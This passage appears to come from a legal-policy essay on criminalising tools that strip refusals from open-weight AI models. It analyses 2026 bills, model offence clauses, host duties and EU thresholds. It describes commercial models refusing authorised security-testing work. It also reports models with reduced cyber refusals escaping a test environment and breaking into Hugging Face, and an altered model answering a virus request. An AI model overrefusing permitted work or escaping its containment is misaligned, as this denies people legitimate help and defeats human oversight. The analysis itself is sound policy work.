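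In *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn that rules aimed further upstream are less precise, and that restricting offensive capabilities may also degrade beneficial ones. A ban on training code would also stop a hospital from using it for legitimate work, while a ban on one altered model would affect only the people who want that model. But there could be many altered models to ban, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its safeguards.

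### Proposals for open-weight models

The public debate in 2026 was mostly about the models rather than the tools for altering them. In July, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he opposed such a ban. He argued that it would do nothing about the attackers he worried about, who were unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

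Amodei wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. He added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to it.

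Critics suspected a commercial motive, because Anthropic has never released an open-weight model. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that made such models good. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and others warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Sacks also objected that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would hold up models for approval while China's developers faced no such delay (Fortune, 2026).

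Amodei responds to the concern about regulatory capture by saying that less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya found the security argument sound in principle and thought this was the right structure, but said that AI companies should not set the threshold alone.

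MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, went further than Amodei. He argued that safety reviews have no force unless the government bans the models that fail them. The ban would work through model-sharing websites such as Hugging Face and the cloud companies that rent out computers to run the models. He quoted the journalist Tony Peng's statement of the usual objection, that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answered that governments also ban guns and child abuse images, although some people still get them.

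That answer is only partly convincing, because a ban on abuse images does some good for every copy it prevents, even if many others survive. If a model could really help someone make a weapon, one surviving copy might be all they need. MacCarthy also assumed that people would need a hosting site or a cloud company to get or run the model, but anyone who downloaded it before the ban already has it, and many models run on a private computer. His ban would be most effective against a model that hadn't been published yet.

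Mishcon de Reya pointed out that commercial models often refuse work that authorised security testers have to do, such as reproducing an exploit on a client's system, even when the tester has written permission. According to the firm, running an open-weight model locally is currently the only reliable way to do such work.

The firm cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing models with their cyber refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, whose defenders were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. The firm suggested tiered access, under which vetted professionals would face fewer restrictions and be accountable for what they did. Anthropic's partners had similar access to Mythos 5 until a Commerce Department letter in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch it off.

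Mandatory testing would create a need for refusal removal. If testers examine an open-weight model only with its safeguards in place, they learn little about the modified versions that some people will be running a week after its release. To test for those, they have to remove the safeguards from a copy, using the kind of tool a drafter might want to ban.

### What the bills before Congress cover

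*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on advanced AI that Congress had in early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

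The three bills impose duties on developers and create powers over models. Published descriptions of them mention no offence of making or supplying refusal-removal tools, and no other American bill with such an offence had been found by then. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people for publishing intimate images without consent, was the only federal AI law that the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed as enacted in its August tracker.

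The July version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) directed officials to define a "substantial" modification of a model, and the bill's text counted money spent on fine-tuning as development spending. But a volunteer who posts a refusal-removal tool online spends almost nothing, and the bill's main duties fall on large developers.

### Three model clauses

With no bill to examine, the earlier laws can at least supply three clauses to test. The function clause defines the tool by what it can do, as export controls do:

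> A person commits an offence if they make, possess or supply software that can reduce how often an AI model refuses requests.

The belief clause copies the most disputed part of Britain's section 3A, including its very broad object:

> A person commits an offence if they supply any program or data that they believe someone is likely to use with an AI model to commit a crime.

The purpose clause combines the Budapest Convention's wording with a short list of grave harms:

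> A person commits an offence if they supply a program or data designed or adapted primarily to remove an AI model's safeguards against a listed harm, and they intend that someone use it to cause that harm, or know that the recipient plans to do so. The listed harms are making a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, and carrying out a cyberattack that endangers life.

The list of weapons comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill that defines a "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must cause or materially enable the harm, either through such a weapon or through certain acts without meaningful human intervention. The purpose clause omits the numerical thresholds because a person who supplies a tool to a poisoner rarely knows how many people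 the poisoner could kill. Thresholds are better suited to large companies, which a law can require to plan for a disaster of a given size.

### How the clauses treat the six test items

The second column gives the result that a sensible law on refusal removal should reach, assuming other offences cover hacking tools and child abuse images.

| Item | Should the clause cover it? | Function clause | Belief clause | Purpose clause |
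|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network scanner | No | No | Possibly (wrong) | No |
| Password cracker | No | No | Possibly (wrong) | No |
| Remote-access program sold on a criminal forum | No, hacking law covers it | No | Possibly (overlap) | No |
| General fine-tuning library | No | Yes (wrong) | Possibly (wrong) | No |
| Refusal-removal tool | Only if the supplier intends or knows of a plan for grave harm | Always (wrong) | If the supplier thinks crime is likely (wrong) | Often not, even if the supplier knows of the plan (wrong) |
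| Adapter for child abuse images | No, a law like section 72 covers it | Probably not | Yes, in most cases (overlap) | No |

The function clause would wrongly cover the library. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so any software that can train a model can reduce refusals, and every university with a copy would be committing an offence. The clause would also wrongly punish a researcher who only keeps the refusal-removal tool on her own computer. It probably would not cover the abuse-image adapter, because an image generator that never refused anything has no refusals to reduce.

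The belief clause causes problems even for hacking tools. AI agents can run ordinary security programs, so the developer of a network scanner may well believe that some intruder's agent will run it. Developers of password crackers and maintainers of popular fine-tuning libraries are in the same position. Section 3A leaves open whether "likely" refers to one download or to everyone who has the program, and all three groups would face that question.

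The belief clause gives the wrong result in two cases involving the refusal-removal tool. Under the clause, a court could convict a researcher who publishes her tool for colleagues and realises that some strangers will use it for fraud, but it would acquit a man who sells the same tool to anyone who pays and never thinks about what they do with it.

The two overlaps matter less because the seller of the remote-access program would probably be guilty under section 3A anyway, and the supplier of the abuse-image adapter would be guilty under section 72 once it is in force. A country without those offences would have gaps if it relied on the belief clause, which doesn't cover making or possessing anything.

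The purpose clause has one serious flaw, which is that "primarily" applies to removing safeguards against a listed harm rather than to removing safeguards in general. Models refuse many kinds of request, and most refusal-removal tools do not single out weapons. A seller could say that he designed his tool primarily for people who want to write violent fiction without interruptions. That might be true, and he would then be not guilty even if he sold it to a man who had told him about a plan to make poison gas. The clause should cover a tool designed "primarily to remove an AI model's safeguards, including safeguards against a listed harm". The seller would then be guilty because he knew about his customer's plan, whichever users he had in mind when he wrote the program.

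### The object and the forbidden act

A drafter can reuse the purpose test from hacking law for fine-tuning tools after moving the word "primarily". Prosecutors could look for the same outward signs of purpose that the German Constitutional Court accepted in 2009.

The function test doesn't carry over to fine-tuning tools. The Wassenaar members could identify a fairly specific function and fix their definition when it covered too much, but fine-tuning is a general technique. The same calculation adjusts a model's parameters whether the model is learning a hospital's house style or losing its refusals. Only the data and the result differ, so rewording the function clause seems unlikely to separate the two.

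A restriction on fine-tuning tools also has to cover what the tools produce. One person can use a refusal-removal tool once and publish the altered model, and nobody who downloads that model needs the tool. This differs from a password cracker, which each thief needs his own copy of. An offence that covered only "software for removing safeguards" would leave the altered model, which is more useful than the tool, in circulation. The purpose clause therefore refers to "a program or data", which should cover adapters and altered models. It could also cover a dataset put together mainly to strip safeguards, but it would not cover a set of questions that researchers use to check whether a model refuses.

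A drafter can easily reuse supplying and offering to supply from section 3A. The drafter should also cover providing a service, as section 72 does, so that the restriction applies to selling an altered model's answers.

The restriction should not cover possession because altered chat models, unlike the generators in section 72, have many lawful uses. People keep them for fiction, for research and to avoid refusals. It should probably not cover making the tools or altered models either, since testers would often have to make their own. In the United States, it would also have to exclude papers that explain how safeguards fail, because the First Amendment probably protects them.

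### The mental element

The intent test can be applied to fine-tuning tools with little change. A knowledge test is also useful, because a seller with a few regular customers may learn exactly what one of them is planning. But it needs a limit, or a prosecutor might argue that the developer of the password cracker with 5,000 downloads knew somebody would misuse it. The purpose clause avoids this by requiring the supplier to know about the plans of "the recipient". A drafter could narrow it further by requiring knowledge of the plans of an identified person or group.

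A test based on the supplier's belief that misuse is likely works even less well for AI than for hacking tools. Criminals often misuse hacking tools, usually with limited damage each time, so a supplier can easily come to believe that misuse is likely. The use of an altered model to make a weapon would be extremely rare. Even a careless supplier would almost never believe it likely, so a test limited to grave harms would hardly ever apply. If the test covered every crime, as the belief clause does, it would mostly apply to suppliers who expected some spam or petty fraud.

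### Exemptions when there is no owner to ask

Hacking law distinguishes a security tester from a thief mainly by whether the system's owner gave permission. No one has an equivalent role for a downloaded model. A researcher with a lawful copy runs it on her own computer, so if the owner's permission were enough, she could give it to herself, and so could a terrorist.

The company that trained the model could give permission instead, but it would be deciding on research that might embarrass it. Most of the 75 companies in the earlier experiment did not give permission. A drafter could also let a minister authorise testers, as Britain plans to do for image generators. But testing whether a chat model refuses requests usually produces text that is legal to possess, so a licensing system would exclude many people who could do the work safely.

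Belgium's reporting deadline is also much less useful for open-weight models, because the developer can fix the next version but not the copies people already have.

The purpose clause reduces the need for an exemption, because a researcher who shares a tool with colleagues neither intends a grave harm nor knows that a colleague is planning one. A sentence stating that research into safeguards is not an offence, modelled on Article 6(2) of the Budapest Convention, would still help. The prosecution should have to disprove the research explanation, as under section 118 of Britain's Terrorism Act, because an independent researcher would have no letter from a client authorizing the work to show the police.

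### Hosts and a review date

The British rule for hosts in sections 72 and 99 protects a website until it knows what a file is, and it would also work well here. A host can usually test whether a chat model refuses requests without creating anything illegal, which makes checking easier than it is for abuse-image adapters. But a low refusal rate proves little about what a model was made for. The hospital's model might also have one, so a host that deleted every model with weak refusals would be applying the function clause on its own initiative. The host would still need to look at how the uploader described the file.

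Most of the hacking laws have no expiry date. An AI offence should expire, perhaps after three years, because nobody knows which models will be dangerous by then or whether removing safeguards will still be cheap. Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open-weight models safer. If that work succeeds, an offence written for today's models may criminalize research that has become harmless, or fail to cover newer techniques.

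American copyright law already requires a review every three years, but researchers must prove that the law is hurting them, which they struggled to do for AI. A better review would make the government produce the evidence, including figures on investigations and charges, which Britain does not publish for section 3A.

### Whether graver harm justifies a wider offence

The purpose clause deliberately excludes someone who publishes a refusal-removal tool without wishing to hurt anyone or knowing anything about any particular user. This exclusion worries many people. Acquitting such a person seems right when the tool is a password cracker, but it is less obviously right for a refusal-removal tool if one of its users might start an epidemic.

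Suppose 100,000 people download her tool, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999999^100,000, or about 9.5%. The expected number of attacks is 0.1, which means about 1,000 expected deaths. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why advocates of a wider offence would not want to wait for evidence of intent, since a supplier could correctly believe that an attack was unlikely and still cause great expected harm.

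Amodei takes biology especially seriously because he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. MacCarthy reported that Andrew Yoon, research director at the non-profit CivAI, asked an altered Chinese model for help in making a dangerous virus, and it answered. The report does not establish that the answer was correct or that a beginner could have followed it, and the size of the risk depends mostly on those two points.

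If the argument succeeds, it supports a recklessness test more than a belief test. Under a recklessness test, a jury could weigh how severe the possible harm was, even if its probability was low, against the benefits of publishing.

The best reply is that a ban should get credit only for the risk it removes. In the example, a perfectly obeyed ban would save 100 expected lives if 90% of would-be attackers could get a similar tool or an already altered model elsewhere, and 10 if 99% could. Someone planning mass murder already faces life in prison, so the ban would mainly influence suppliers, and the careful ones would obey first. Mishcon de Reya argues that restrictions do very little against well-resourced attackers, though it accepts that keeping weights closed makes attacks harder for less capable ones.

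Saving 100 lives would still be a good reason for a law, so critics also have to show that the ban would do some harm. Testers use the same tools to identify dangerous models, and defenders respond to attacks using models that refuse fewer requests. If fear of prosecution stopped enough of that work, the ban could cause more deaths than it prevented. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, but the German withdrawals after 2007 suggest that defenders would react quickly to a vague offence.

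On present evidence, the reply seems stronger for tools that work on any model than for an altered copy of an exceptionally capable model, because ordinary models add little danger and substitutes are easy to find. A drafter could therefore limit a recklessness offence to models that had failed an official safety test. Suppliers could then look up whether the offence applied to the model they were working on. But governments would have to run these tests and publish the results, and a public list of the most dangerous models would also interest attackers.

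### Duties on hosts and original developers

Several alternatives don't require proof of anyone's state of mind. A regulator could require large hosting sites to remove models that fail an official test, act on reports, and limit the riskiest files to verified users. There are far fewer large hosts than uploaders, and a regulator can locate and fine most of them. The files could move to a host abroad, and cautious hosts might also delete researchers' work. Even so, wrongly removing a file is a much smaller injustice than a wrongful conviction, and a host can restore the file the next day.

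A paid fine-tuning service could have a similar duty to test a customer's model for lost safeguards before returning it. This might be the cheapest control, because the company already has the model on its own computers. It could simply warn the hospital that the model's refusals had weakened. But someone who removes safeguards on his own machine would never use the service.

Duties on the original developer apply earlier, before a model is released. The California Legislature passed a bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have stopped developers from releasing a covered model, or a derivative of one, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Developers would therefore have had to consider what other people might turn a model into before publishing its weights.

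The SAFE AI Act uses civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For an open-weight model, that power would be useful mainly before release. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same limitation because it would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026), which is not practical for downloaded copies.

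Legislators could also make developers pay for disasters. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that a model was defective. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, says in its summary that every frontier developer in the chain would be liable for the whole loss, and that they would then divide the cost according to their contributions. It also says that open-weight releases "carry responsibility", so a company might have to pay for harm done with a copy someone else had altered.

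This would give companies a strong reason to test altered versions before publishing weights. It might also lead them to publish no weights at all, even for models whose benefits outweigh their risks, because the company bears the liability while most of the benefit goes to others. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly is less strict. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and some harm that a model causes in combination with other software. The first exclusion follows the same reasoning as the reply to the grave-harm argument, that a model adds little risk by repeating information already available in a library.

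### The EU's threshold for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, among other duties. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. To decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a threshold for the computing power spent on the modification, set at one third of that used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original amount, the guidelines substitute a third of the Act's general threshold for that type of model.

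Suppose a company trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Further training takes roughly the same computation per token, so a modifier would become a provider after training the model on about 5 trillion more. A hospital that trained it on discharge letters containing 10 million tokens would use one 500,000th of that amount, so it would not become a provider and would avoid the paperwork required of one.

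The threshold also exempts people who remove refusals, because this takes little computation. Measuring computation is a reasonable way to identify companies that have practically built a new model, but a change that takes little computation can still matter a lot for safety. A threshold low enough to include refusal removal would also cover the hospital and almost everyone else who fine-tunes a model. A rule triggered by a change in the model's behaviour would cover the same people as the function clause, though they would have to file paperwork and would not face prison.

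A lighter duty might be more useful. The EU could require anyone who publishes a modified model to state whether they tested its refusals and what they found. This would take the hospital little effort if it shared its model, and would give hosts a claim to check. People who remove refusals on purpose might not object, since many of them already advertise the removal.
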